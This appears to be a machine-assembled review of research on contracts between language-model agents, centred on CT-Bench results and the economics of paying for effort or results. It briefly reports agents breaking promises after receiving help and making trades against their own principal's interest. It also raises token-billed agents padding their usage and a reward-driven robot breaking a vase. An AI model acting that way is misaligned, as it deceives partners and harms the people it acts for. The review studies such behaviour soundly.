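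The main theorem covers Markov games in which every agent can see the full situation. In a Markov game, the current situation and the agents' actions determine their rewards and what happens next. If the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each agent's plan is still its best choice at every point the game could reach, which excludes promises that an agent would rather break when the time came. The theorem is stronger than a proof that a good equilibrium exists, because it also rules out bad ones.

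One agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the others accept. They will accept if it leaves them at least as well off as they would be without it. The proposer therefore does best by choosing terms that make the agents' total payoff as large as possible, giving the others just enough to accept, and keeping the rest. A rich set of contracts always includes one under which any agent that departs from the best joint plan loses more than it gains.

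The theorem guarantees the largest total but not a fair division, since the proposer takes all the gain. If Red could propose any transfer on the asymmetric board, it could demand all 75 of Blue's points. Red would then have 140 and Blue would have 0, which is what Blue would get without a deal. CT-Bench limits this through its 20-point cap and Blue's ability to make counteroffers.

The theorem also requires a single proposer. The 2022 paper gives an example in which the result fails when several agents can propose contracts. The theorem further assumes that agents find the equilibrium. Language models may well not find the best contract even when one exists, since the two copies of GPT-4.1 on board 24 had trouble agreeing on the colours of the squares.

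Haupt and colleagues show that richer sets of contracts lead to higher total reward even when agents cannot see everything. Their agents use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error from the rewards they receive. A larger set of contracts is harder for agents to explore, so the researchers developed a training method that helps them do so. The 2022 paper reports tests in five settings, with two, four and eight agents. Tests in this line of research range from single-move games to simulations of traffic, pollution control and the use of a shared resource. Contracts helped the agents learn to cooperate.

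These experiments support the theory for agents that can practise many times with a prepared family of contracts. Wyse and colleagues point out that agents in earlier work of this kind bargained over only one number in a fixed contract, while their own agents have to work out the terms in conversation. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a principal learns to guide an agent through a long task with a series of contracts that pay for observable results. This would let the principal adjust the terms as the work proceeds, which CT-Bench doesn't allow.

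### Paying for effort or for results

Economists have studied the same choice for decades in contracts between people. They usually use "principal" for the party that pays and "agent" for the party that does the work. "Payer" and "worker" are clearer here because each AI agent in a contract has a principal of its own.

The best contract depends first on what the payer can observe. In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström considers a worker whose effort affects the result but doesn't fully determine it. If the payer can see the effort, she can use what he calls a forcing contract, which pays a fixed wage for the right amount of effort and penalises anything else. A tile-level contract is similar, because the game software tracks every move and can make the giver pay.

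If the payer sees only the result, she has to tie the worker's pay to it. This gives him a reason to work hard, but it also makes his pay depend partly on luck. Holmström's example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks. In the units of his model, the owner would pay a fixed wage of 1/4 for an effort of 1 if she could observe the effort. If she can observe only how long the machine runs, the best contract gets an effort of only 1/2. The repairman earns 1/16 if the machine breaks at once, 1/4 if it lasts the average time, and more if it lasts longer.

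The contract gets less than full effort from the repairman because he dislikes risk. Stronger incentives would make his pay less certain, and the owner would have to compensate him for that. Holmström's Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives three cases in which paying for results loses nothing. In the first, there is no uncertainty about the result. In the second, the worker is risk-neutral, meaning he cares only about his average pay. In the third, some bad results are possible only if the worker has slacked, so the payer can punish those severely without ever punishing a worker who did his job.

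An AI agent told to maximise its score may well behave as if risk-neutral. A company that runs thousands of agents might do the same, because it can average out their gains and losses. A person who uses one agent to negotiate the sale of a house has more reason to worry about a bad result.

Even a risk-neutral helper needs to consider how likely its partner is to finish. On board 53, Red gives up a chip worth 5 points in the hope of receiving 18, so Red gains on average by helping if Blue's chance of finishing is more than about 28%. If Blue had promised only 6 points, its chance would have to be above 83%. In a tile-level swap, Red's benefit doesn't depend on whether Blue finishes, as long as Red reaches the squares Blue agreed to pay for and then the goal.

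Better information can reduce the worker's risk. Holmström extends the repairman example by adding a part the repairman cannot control. If the owner can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when the failure was not his responsibility. More generally, extra information improves the contract if and only if it reveals something about the worker's action that the result alone does not. This holds even for very unreliable information, as long as it costs nothing to collect and use.

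In CT-Bench, whether a player's result shows that the other player helped depends on the board. On a mutually dependent board, Blue cannot finish without Red's chips, so Blue's finish proves that Red helped. If Blue fails, Red may have refused to help or Blue may have taken a wrong turn. On an independent board, Blue's finish is no evidence that Red helped. The game already tracks which player paid for each move, and that record would settle whether Red helped.

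Outside a board game, checking the work may be expensive. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) models a payer who first sees a cheap, rough evaluation of a language model's output and can then pay for a fuller one. Holmström described a similar arrangement in 1979, in which the payer investigates only if the result is bad enough. The 2026 model also makes the standard assumption that the worker never has to pay the payer, which limits how far a contract can punish bad results.

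An agent's actions are particularly hard to observe when the agent is a language model. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) considers a payer who sees the final output but not the reasoning behind it. Agents often charge by the token, a small piece of text that a language model reads or writes, so the payer is in effect paying for actions they cannot judge. The agent earns more by using more tokens, whether or not they improve the answer, and has too little incentive to make the kinds of effort that are not billed.

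The paper instead analyses a linear contract, under which the agent receives a fixed share, between 0 and 1, of any increase in the result's value. The agent chooses which model to use and how many tokens to use, and each additional token improves the answer less than the one before. If the agent's share is half, it will stop once a further improvement would cost it more than half of what that improvement is worth to the payer. Paying for results therefore gives the agent a reason to use tokens well, but the agent may still stop too early.

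*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) also recommends paying AI agents for outcomes. It assumes that an agent maximises its payment minus the cost of doing the task, and acknowledges that this partly conflates the agent with the company that provides it. The distinction matters because a company that wants higher profits can choose a cheaper model or change its prices, even if the model has no interest in money.

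Paying for results has a further problem when the payer can measure only some of them. In *Multitask principal–agent analyses* (1991), Holmström and Paul Milgrom describe a contractor who remodels a home. The client can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy, his attention to detail or the quality of his advice. The job is worthless to her if he entirely neglects the things she can't measure, and a bonus for finishing on time would draw his effort away from them.

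They show that, among the contracts they study, the best one pays this contractor a fixed wage with no bonus, even if he is risk-neutral. The result depends on the assumption that he enjoys the work up to a point, so he will do some of it without extra pay. An AI agent trained to do its tasks well might resemble him, but one that follows CT-Bench's instruction to care only about its own score would have no reason to help in return for a fixed payment.

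Holmström's lecture gives the American bank Wells Fargo as a warning. The bank rewarded branch managers for selling customers more products, and some of them opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts made the bank about $2.6 million, but it had to pay $185 million in penalties and badly damaged its reputation. The managers had raised the number that determined their bonuses without doing the work it was meant to measure.

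An outcome-level contract in CT-Bench can lead to a milder form of neglect, because Red receives the same payment whether Blue finishes with many chips or few. Suppose Blue can finish alone in eight moves, or in six if Red pays for one of them. By helping, Red would give up 5 points and save Blue three chips, worth 15. Red is paid either way, so it does better by refusing, which leaves their combined score 10 points lower. A tile-level contract that named the right square would secure the shorter route, but only if the agents had spotted it before play began.

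## Which kind of contract works better, and for whom?

Wyse and colleagues had each of their six models play against a copy of itself on all 80 CT-Bench boards. When players had to rely on Pay-for-Partner promises, tile-level contracts raised the average score substantially compared with having no contract, while outcome-level contracts barely changed it. But only three of the models benefited much, and on asymmetric boards the gain went to the weaker player.

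The main measure is normalised joint reward, which is the two players' combined score divided by 140, the highest they could reach. The second is the share of games in which both players finish. For asymmetric boards, Wyse and colleagues also count how often both players beat their baselines, the most each could have scored alone. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which for two players is the difference between their scores divided by twice their sum. It ranges from 0 (equal scores) to 0.5 (one player has everything).

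The players could get a joint reward of 0.50 without ever helping each other, if every solo route takes six moves. Both would finish on the 20 independent boards (25% of games), only Red on the 40 asymmetric boards, and neither on the 20 mutually dependent boards. The scores below are averages over the six models.

| | Joint reward, Pay-for-Partner | Both finish, Pay-for-Partner | Joint reward, immediate swaps | Both finish, immediate swaps |
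|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No contract | 0.77 | 60% | 0.81 | 65% |
| Outcome-level | 0.78 | 62% | 0.82 | 66% |
| Tile-level, code | 0.89 | 79% | 0.84 | 71% |

### When help comes later

With Pay-for-Partner arrangements and no contract, the players got a little over half of what cooperation could add to the 0.50 they would score alone. Coded tile-level contracts raised this share to nearly 80%. The plain-language version didn't have the same advantage, with an average score of only 0.75.

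The improvement was fairly consistent across boards. Coded tile-level contracts had the highest or joint-highest finishing rate on 45 of the 60 boards where at least one player needs help, compared with 6 boards for no contract. On mutually dependent boards, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract and 79% with a tile-level one. The overall averages imply a bigger rise on asymmetric boards, from about 40% to just under 70%, assuming both players finish on nearly every independent board.

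Players with tile-level contracts also made 38% fewer Pay-for-Partner arrangements, as one would expect if the contracts replaced some of these promises. On mutually dependent boards, many players still needed some voluntary help, because each needed two chips from its partner and the contracts covered only about 1.3 squares per player.

The averages hide a sharp split between models. This table gives the percentage of Pay-for-Partner games in which both players finished.

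| Model | No contract | Outcome-level | Tile-level, code | Change with tile-level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 43 | 46 | 76 | +33 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 82 | 80 | 86 | +4 |
| Llama Maverick | 95 | 99 | 94 | −1 |
| Llama Scout | 71 | 70 | 69 | −2 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 44 | 49 | 80 | +36 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 26 | 28 | 68 | +42 |

The average gain from tile-level contracts is 19 percentage points, but no model's gain was close to that. Three of the six models gained between 33 and 42 points, and the other three changed so little that chance could explain it. A different six models could therefore have produced a much larger or smaller average.

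The models that cooperated least without a contract gained most from having one. Qwen-3-30B's 26% is almost exactly what two players would manage if they never helped each other. Llama Maverick, at 95%, had little room to improve. Llama Scout is harder to explain because at least one of its players got stuck in 29% of games without a contract, yet it did no better with tile-level contracts, which it signed in 91% of games.

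Five of the six models played each board only once, so luck may have affected some of these figures. The repeated games with GPT-4.1 make this less of a concern. Its results varied more than twice as much between boards as between repeats on the same board, and the ranking of the contracts was the same with one run as with five.

### When players swap chips at once

Contracts matter much less in the version of the game with immediate swaps. The advantage of tile-level contracts over no contract falls from 0.12 to 0.03 in joint reward, and from 19 to 6 percentage points in the share of games both players finish. Tile-level contracts still do best on asymmetric boards, but outcome-level contracts do best on mutually dependent boards, with a joint reward of 0.95 compared with 0.93 for players without a contract.

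This is probably because players who exchange chips on the spot don't need to trust each other, so a contract that enforces future help adds little.

The results for individual models mostly support this explanation. Without a contract, Qwen-3-30B's joint reward was 0.74 with immediate swaps and 0.52 under Pay-for-Partner, while Qwen-3-235B's was 0.84 with swaps and 0.66 under Pay-for-Partner. Both models often broke their promises. Haiku 4.5 and Llama Maverick mostly kept theirs, and both did worse with immediate swaps. Haiku's joint reward was 0.76 with swaps and 0.91 under Pay-for-Partner. Delay therefore seems to hurt players that can't rely on each other and may help those that can, possibly because a player gives up nothing until its partner reaches the square. Llama Scout doesn't fit the pattern, since it broke about half its promises but scored about the same in both versions.

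The tile-level contracts did slightly worse with immediate swaps (0.84) than under Pay-for-Partner (0.89). Players that could sign them traded a little more than half as much as players without a contract. Some may have relied on a contract that did not cover every chip they needed.

### Who gets the gain

On asymmetric boards under Pay-for-Partner, the weaker player's average score was 68% higher with tile-level contracts than with no contract. The score of the stronger player, Red, did not change significantly. Red could have used its position to ask for more, but in 49% of tile-level contracts on these boards, each player paid for the same number of the other's squares. Given the payoffs on these boards, a one-for-one deal leaves Red no better off than finishing alone.

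Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models struggle to consider the contract together with the new route it would open, and so settle for an even split. The prompt may have made this worse, because the best route it listed for Red was one Red could complete alone, rather than one where Red would gain the most from a tile-level deal.

The two players rarely both came out ahead. In Pay-for-Partner games without a contract, no model beat the baseline for both players on any asymmetric board. Both players beat their baselines in 10% of these games with outcome-level contracts and 6% with tile-level contracts. This happened more often with immediate swaps, at 20% without a contract, 26% with outcome-level contracts and 17% with tile-level contracts. The two Llama models had the highest rates, 45% and 47%, with outcome-level contracts.

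So the contract with the highest joint reward is not the one that most often benefits both sides. The models were told to cooperate only if they would strictly benefit, so a Red player that followed its instructions would refuse a deal that left its score unchanged. Part of the tile-level contract's success on asymmetric boards therefore depends on stronger players signing deals that do nothing for them. Such deals benefit Blue's principal, but Red's principal would have no reason to want them.

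A high joint score may not mean that an agent serves its principal well, and the Llama models are the clearest example. In the immediate-swap games, Wyse and colleagues counted "bad" trades, in which a player that could finish alone gained nothing or lost points. Both Llama models made far more of these trades than the other models. Llama Maverick also had the highest joint reward of any model when there was no contract, and these trades may be part of the reason.

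Outcome-level contracts divide the promised points much less evenly. In 39% of cases on asymmetric boards, only one player was promised any points by the other, which Wyse and colleagues call "winner takes all". For the two Qwen models, the figure was 74%. These terms are less harsh than they look. The 18-point deal on board 53 would give final scores of 83 and 57, a Gini coefficient of 0.09, compared with 0.5 if there is no deal and Blue gets stuck.

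Inequality in CT-Bench depends mainly on whether both players finish. A weaker player does better if it reaches the goal under a lopsided contract than if it falls short under a balanced one. Under Pay-for-Partner, the average Gini coefficient was 0.18 without a contract, 0.17 with outcome-level contracts and 0.12 with tile-level contracts.

Red spoke first, which may explain why it got about 60% of the points even on evenly matched boards, while tile-level splits stayed close to equal. An opening number may pull the final number towards it, whereas in tile-level negotiations the board limits which squares are worth asking for. Wyse and colleagues did not let Blue open in self-play, so some other difference between the roles could explain Red's advantage.

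Experiments give mixed support for the idea that going first helps in a price negotiation. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), models haggled over a camera, and the average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations in which nine models bargained over the quantity and payment in a supply contract. About how the two sides split the gains, 90% of the explained variation came from how patient the prompt told each side to be. The other 10% came from who proposed first, what the buyer privately knew about demand and how capable the models were. Going first may therefore help without being one of the main things that decide who does well.

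Liang and Xu also found that the buyer's share of the gains varied widely between providers. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer received on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. CT-Bench's main results all come from self-play, so they can't show how a model's habits would affect its results against a different model.

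### When two different models play

Wyse and colleagues ran a smaller test with mixed pairs. They matched GPT-4.1 with Haiku 4.5 and with Qwen-3-30B on the 20 mutually dependent boards, under Pay-for-Partner, and each model played both roles. The table gives the average scores, with the first speaker's score listed first.

| First speaker, second speaker | No contract | Outcome-level | Tile-level, code |
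|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1, Haiku 4.5 | 69.5, 60.5 | 68.6, 62.4 | 60.0, 60.0 |
| Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 | 63.0, 70.5 | 58.2, 69.3 | 60.8, 59.0 |
| GPT-4.1, Qwen-3-30B | 0.0, 8.0 | 0.1, 3.9 | 54.0, 47.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B, GPT-4.1 | 51.5, 3.2 | 34.6, 3.9 | 65.2, 48.5 |

GPT-4.1 scored almost nothing against Qwen-3-30B unless the two had a tile-level contract. When Qwen went first, it used GPT-4.1's help to reach the goal and then stopped cooperating. When Qwen went second, it turned down trades that would have helped both players. An outcome-level contract did not fix either problem, even though it offered Qwen points for getting its partner to the goal. Under a tile-level contract, Qwen could no longer choose whether to cooperate, and both players scored well. GPT-4.1 still scored somewhat below the 63.5 points it averaged with a tile-level contract against a copy of itself.

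With Haiku 4.5 as the partner, tile-level contracts did not help and may have hurt. The two models scored between 130 and 134 together without a contract, and about 120 with a tile-level one. Each figure comes from only 20 games, and being stranded once lowers a player's average by about 3.5 points, so three or four extra failures in each order of play would account for the whole drop. But Haiku's score against a copy of itself also fell, from a perfect 70 without a contract to 65. Two players that already keep their promises gain little from enforcement, and under a contract they can also fail by listing the wrong squares or running out of a chip they owe.

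An agent's principal would therefore want to know how reliable the partner is likely to be before choosing a contract. A tile-level contract is most useful when the partner is unreliable or unknown, but the simpler arrangement may do as well or better when the partner has good reason to keep its promises.

### Does it matter what the contract names or what it enforces?

CT-Bench does not isolate the effect of paying for actions rather than results, because only the tile-level contract also guarantees that the help is given. The outcome-level contract may have done poorly under Pay-for-Partner because it lacked that guarantee, or because the payments were too small to make helping worthwhile.

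A later experiment changes what the contract enforces but keeps the price the same. In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave agents a one-off version of the hold-up problem. A seller can spend $8,000 adapting a product for one buyer. The adaptation raises the product's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000 but is useless to anyone else. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted the product, but no court could verify it.

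Two of the contracts give the buyer an option to buy at $15,000. If the buyer declines the binding option, there can be no sale. If it declines the renegotiable option, it can then offer a price of its own. It can offer almost nothing, because the seller has already spent the $8,000 and is better off with $1,000 than with nothing. A seller that foresees this has no reason to adapt the product.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol behaved just as this reasoning predicts. Sellers adapted the product in all 288 games with the binding option and in none of the 864 games with the renegotiable option, no contract or a non-binding suggested price. People followed the prediction less closely. In a laboratory experiment that Hoppe and Schmitz published in 2011, sellers invested in 41.5% of pairs without a contract, 67.2% with a renegotiable option and 90.9% with a binding one.

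Neither option contract requires the seller to adapt anything. The binding one works because the buyer wants the product at $15,000 only if the seller has adapted it, and can't get it any other way. So a contract can get one side to do something it doesn't mention, as long as the other side can't get the benefit on better terms. By the same logic, an outcome-level contract with large enough payments might work about as well as a tile-level one between agents that follow their incentives this closely.

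Automatic enforcement alone was not enough. Yao and colleagues also tried a contract under which the sale always went ahead at $15,000. The seller would get the money with or without the adaptation, so it had no reason to pay for one, and every buyer refused to sign.

*CoopEval* tests one of the combinations missing from CT-Bench, in which an action triggers a payment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports average scores of 0.072 without any mechanism and 0.801 with these contracts, on a scale where 0 is roughly what players get if nobody cooperates. The games are much simpler than CT-Bench, since each player makes only one choice and can see every payoff. But the result suggests that a contract can work well by attaching payments to actions, without moving any resource from one player to the other.

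### Would newer models do the same?

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of CT-Bench on models newer than the original six from 2025. The closest evidence comes from other games, and it is mixed.

Yao and colleagues' agents paid close attention to their payoffs. When the researchers changed the option price so that adapting would cost the seller money, 184 of the 185 sellers that reached the decision did not adapt. Agents this careful might raise some CT-Bench results and lower others. Outcome-level contracts could do better, because a partner would respond as soon as the payment exceeded what it lost by helping. But a stronger player might refuse equal tile-level swaps that bring it nothing, which would remove some of the gain on asymmetric boards.

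However, Yao and colleagues' agents had only a few options, and in the main games the rules gave the payoff for each outcome. Liang and Xu also included the payoff formulas in their prompts. Their weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost one side money in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

A contract's value is harder to work out when deliveries can go wrong. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate supply contracts in ContractSim, a simulation with changing prices, spoilage and lost deliveries. The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but only 84.9% of the contracts would have left both sides better off if both had complied. In one of the most uncertain settings, just three of the nine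 pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. This suggests that even newer models can sign bad deals when they have to calculate a contract's value themselves.

CT-Bench helped each player by showing it a best route for itself and one for its partner. This probably helped tile-level contracts most, because players have to name individual squares in them. Without the routes, more of these contracts might have listed squares that nobody needed, and their advantage over contracts with only two numbers could have been smaller.

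Information about the other side can also change how hard agents bargain. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models in a game where two agents exchange units of two resources and, as in CT-Bench, can send at most eight messages in total. Each agent knew either which resource the other preferred or exactly how much the other valued each unit. When agents knew the exact values, GPT-6 Sol's gains fell from 98% to 91% of the maximum, but Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 72% to 86%. GPT-6 Sol and two other models also made more counteroffers that increased their own share but shrank the total. CT-Bench players could see each other's chips and routes, so if that information were private, the same contracts might produce more cooperation between some models and less between others.

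## Does it matter whether a contract is code or plain language?

In CT-Bench, coded tile-level contracts helped players a great deal, but the same kind of contract left in plain language did not. On mutually dependent boards with Pay-for-Partner arrangements, both players finished in 79% of games with the coded contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with the plain-language one.

### How the plain-language contract works

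The agents negotiate over squares as before. Once both accept, their whole conversation becomes the contract. Each time a player tries to move, the judge model reads the conversation and decides whether the agreement covers that move. If it does, the software transfers the chip, as it would under a coded contract. If it doesn't, the player has to use its own chip or rely on a voluntary promise.

Software therefore enforces both versions, which differ mainly in when the judge interprets the deal. For a coded contract, the judge interprets the deal once, before play, and both agents check the result. A plain-language contract is interpreted again at every move, and the agents never approve the judge's reading. If the agents on board 24 had used a plain-language contract, the judge would have had to pick the final terms out of a conversation with several rejected offers, in which the goal square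 was sometimes red and sometimes green.

The table shows how often both players finished with a plain-language contract, across all 80 boards. The last two columns give the difference in percentage points from the other versions.

| Model | Both finish, plain language (%) | Compared with no contract | Compared with code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | +12 | −21 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 65 | −17 | −21 |
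| Llama Maverick | 62 | −33 | −32 |
| Llama Scout | 65 | −6 | −4 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 65 | +21 | −15 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 29 | +3 | −39 |
| Average | 57 | −3 | −22 |

All six models did worse with plain language than with code, but whether a plain-language contract is better than none can depend on whether the players already keep their promises. Llama Maverick and Haiku 4.5, which had cooperated well without a contract, lost the most from having a plain-language one. On mutually dependent boards, two copies of Haiku averaged a perfect 70 points each with no contract and 39.1 with a plain-language one. Two copies of Qwen-3-30B, which hardly cooperated without a contract, went from 5.8 to 42.5, not far below the 50.0 they scored with code.

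### Why it did worse than code

Wyse and colleagues argue that a plain-language contract made the agents too confident that they had all the help they needed. They argue that neither the terms nor the judge was to blame, because the agents' contracts covered about 2.6 squares per game in both versions and the judge made only three mistakes in 1,155 approved moves.

With either kind of contract, players on mutually dependent boards usually still had to arrange some help during play. Players with coded contracts proposed 3.0 Pay-for-Partner arrangements per game, and their partners accepted 1.4. Players with plain-language contracts proposed 1.4, and their partners accepted 0.7. Partners accepted about half of the proposals in both cases, so the main difference was that players with plain-language contracts asked for help less often.

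The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. When a model declined to trade, it cited the contract as a reason it didn't need to trade in 94% of cases with plain-language contracts and 74% with code contracts. In the version with immediate swaps, the figures were 86% and 60%. Plain-language contracts also did badly in that version, with a joint reward of 0.64 on mutually dependent boards, compared with 0.93 without a contract.

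This explanation fits Haiku's results well, because a player with a reliable partner would lose a lot if it stopped asking for help. But a model's stated reason for a decision may not be the real cause, and 74% is already a high figure for a contract that worked. A more direct test would have been to remind the agents which squares their contract left uncovered, but Wyse and colleagues did not try this.

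The two versions also differ in more than wording, because only agents with a coded contract have a short list of squares to confirm before play and compare with their route later. Giving agents with a plain-language contract the same list, while still letting the judge decide each move, would show whether the language misled them or they just lacked a clear summary.

The judge's error rate is based only on the moves it approved. In all three mistakes, it confused a square with a nearby one in the contract. On board 75, for example, it made Red cover Blue's move to (2,0) when the contract covered only (2,1) and (2,2). The giver loses only 5 points from a mistake like this. Wrongly rejecting a move could strand a player that would otherwise have scored about 70, but Wyse and colleagues give no figure for wrong rejections. These were probably uncommon, since players used almost the same number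 of covered squares with both kinds of contract. That comparison would miss them, though, if the plain-language contracts had covered more squares to begin with.

Chance may also have affected the plain-language results more than the others. When Wyse and colleagues increased the number of runs per board from one to five, GPT-4.1's finishing rate changed by 10 percentage points with plain-language contracts, but by about 3 points or less with either of the coded contracts.

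### An earlier experiment in Minecraft

Language models had already made plain-language contracts in the video game Minecraft. In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) adapted Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the game, so that two agents could negotiate a contract and a judge could assess how it applied. They based the contracts on the binding reward transfers that Haupt and colleagues study, so the contracts changed only how much reward each agent ended up with.

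In one setting, two agents called Gizmo and Glitch could mine 12 pieces of iron and 6 diamonds. Each piece of iron was worth 4 emeralds to Gizmo, and each diamond was worth 5 to Glitch. They agreed that Gizmo would take the iron, worth 48 emeralds, and Glitch the diamonds, worth 30. They then bargained over how many emeralds Gizmo would transfer at the end. Gizmo offered 10, Glitch asked for 14, and Gizmo countered with 9, which would have left them with 39 each. Glitch asked for 11 because diamonds took more effort to mine, and Gizmo accepted, which left Gizmo with 37 and Glitch with 41.

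In the other setting, agents collected mushrooms that grew back only if a river had fewer than seven blocks of slime in it. The best contract gave each agent one job throughout. A contract that made agents switch jobs regularly was less effective, but still better than no contract. Yocum and colleagues call their experiments preliminary. The experiments show that language models can reach useful agreements of this kind, but not how often they do.

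The mining contract was two sentences long and did not specify whether Gizmo would still owe 11 emeralds if Glitch took some of the iron or found only three diamonds. In either case, someone would have to decide what the agents had meant.

### What code and language can each express

Code works well when the terms are as simple as CT-Bench's lists of squares, because they leave little to argue about later.

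Many agreements need more than this. Sajja and colleagues point out that natural language lets agents agree on duties that change over time, on what happens if something goes wrong, and on qualities that are hard to measure. For example, a caterer can promise that the food will be fresh, but a program could enforce that promise only if it had a test for freshness or asked someone to judge.

The supplier simulation ContractSim needs a formal version of each contract to measure the contract's quality. It treats the contract as a condition on everything that happens during the game. A pair of strategies complies if it meets that condition with at least a set probability, 1 − ε, so a sensible plan that fails through rare bad luck can still count as compliant. Translating a contract into this form can reveal that its terms allow many ways of complying without specifying which one the parties want,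 or that they are impossible to meet in some situations.

Turning an agreement into code still requires interpretation, but this happens earlier, when the code is written. *Legal Compliance Evaluation of Smart Contracts Generated By Large Language Models* (2025) examines smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. A model that writes one from a legal contract has to identify each party's obligations (duties to act under certain conditions) and powers (rights to change the other party's legal position). If a contract lets a buyer cancel and the model leaves this out, the program may run without errors but not let the buyer cancel.

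Code can also enforce a bad rule. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, had groups of agents fish from a shared pond that refilled each month. The agents could write plain-language contracts that nothing enforced, or contracts that another model turned into enforced Python code. When the agents knew the refill rate, they could in principle have written the best possible rule, but they often set their fishing limits too low. Selfish agents achieved 65% of the possible catch with coded contracts and 84% without a contract, although the fish stocks lasted longer with coded contracts (8.3 months compared with 6.2). Agents renegotiated in only 12.2% of the rounds in which a coded contract was clearly inefficient. Plain-language contracts increased the total catch. Only the coded contracts were enforced, so the difference may come from enforcement more than from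 the form of the contract.

Huang and colleagues say the models seemed good at translating the agents' agreements into code, but they did not measure how faithfully the code reflected those agreements. Their design borrows from the Ricardian contract, a 2004 proposal that combines code and plain language. The parties write a binding agreement in ordinary language, software carries out as much of it as possible, and a court settles disputes by reading the original text.

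### Why contracts have gaps

A complete contract would say what each party should do and receive in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why real contracts are incomplete. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out a lot. The parties probably don't expect delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

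Some gaps exist because nobody thought of the situation, or because writing a term for it would cost more than it was worth. The parties may also leave out a term because a court could not check whether the event it covers had happened. A gap can also be deliberate. The parties may plan to renegotiate when they know more, or prefer to let a court decide later with better information. A seller who knows that deliveries often fail may not ask for a term about failed deliveries, because asking would reveal the problem.

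AI agents may be able to draft long contracts with little effort, which should reduce the gaps that exist because writing out more terms takes too much work. They will still face events they didn't foresee and facts that nobody can verify, and they may have the same reasons as people to hide what they know.

People manage with incomplete contracts because laws and social norms supply many of the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a worker who are each rewarded for every box they carry across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the robot will knock it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. The worker will walk around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel guilty. She can also expect a court to reject unreasonable terms, such as a duty to finish the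 job after her employer has locked her out.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write mainly about the goals that designers give AI systems, which they see as incomplete contracts between people and machines. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, since nobody can specify the right reward for every possible input and output. In a contract between two agents, a judge model could fill gaps as a court does. CT-Bench's judge has an easier task because it only has to determine what the agents agreed, not what they would have agreed about a situation they hadn't considered.

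A language model probably knows enough about ordinary life to work out that it shouldn't break the vase, but it may still have no reason to be careful. The worker's reasons for care depend largely on what will happen to her afterwards, and an agent whose operator can replace it may not share them.

### When a contract can't tell two situations apart

Huang and colleagues prove that some gaps cause losses that no contract written in the same terms can remove. In their model, the world can be in different states, and each agent's payoff depends on the state and on what all the agents do. The best outcome in a state is the combination of actions with the highest total payoff.

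A contract language divides the states into groups called cells. A contract can set different rules for different cells, but it must apply the same rule to every state within a cell. A cell is incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in all of its states.

Suppose a contract for peas can mention delivery and payment, but not the weather. An ordinary week and a week with a hurricane then belong to the same cell. The peas are worth $250 to the buyer. Supplying them costs the seller $120 in an ordinary week and $900 after a hurricane, so he should deliver only in the ordinary week. The cell is incontractible because the contract can't require delivery in one week and not the other.

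A contract that can't mention the weather doesn't have to cause a loss. If the buyer pays $200 on delivery, the seller makes $80 by delivering in an ordinary week and would lose $700 by delivering after a hurricane. He can see the weather himself, so he delivers only when it's worthwhile. Adding a harsh automatic penalty can be worse than leaving the weather out. With a $1,000 penalty for not delivering, he would deliver even after the hurricane and spend $900 on peas worth $250.

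The theorem therefore assumes a stronger condition, strict incontractibility: under every available contract, some state that has a chance of occurring must have no equilibrium among its best combinations of actions. Self-interested agents will then fall short of the highest expected total payoff, even if they always play the best equilibrium the contract allows. The expected loss is at least p × γ, where p is the probability of the least likely state and γ is the smallest possible shortfall from the best total in any state. This minimum may be tiny if one of the states is very unlikely.

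That condition already contains much of the conclusion. The more informative results show when it holds in a social dilemma. It holds when breaking the agreement leaves exactly the same evidence as keeping it, so the contract has to treat both the same way. It also holds when a breach is visible but the largest possible penalty is too small to deter it.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem of missing evidence with two firms whose agents develop software together. A contract can detect whether each firm contributes, but not how much effort it makes. Suppose high effort costs a firm $12,000 and adds $20,000 to the value of the software, while low effort costs $6,000 and adds $10,000. If the firms share the value equally, each firm's gain in thousands of dollars is:

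| This firm's choice | Other firm contributes nothing | Other firm makes low effort | Other firm makes high effort |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contribute nothing | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Low effort | −1 | 4 | 9 |
| High effort | −2 | 3 | 8 |

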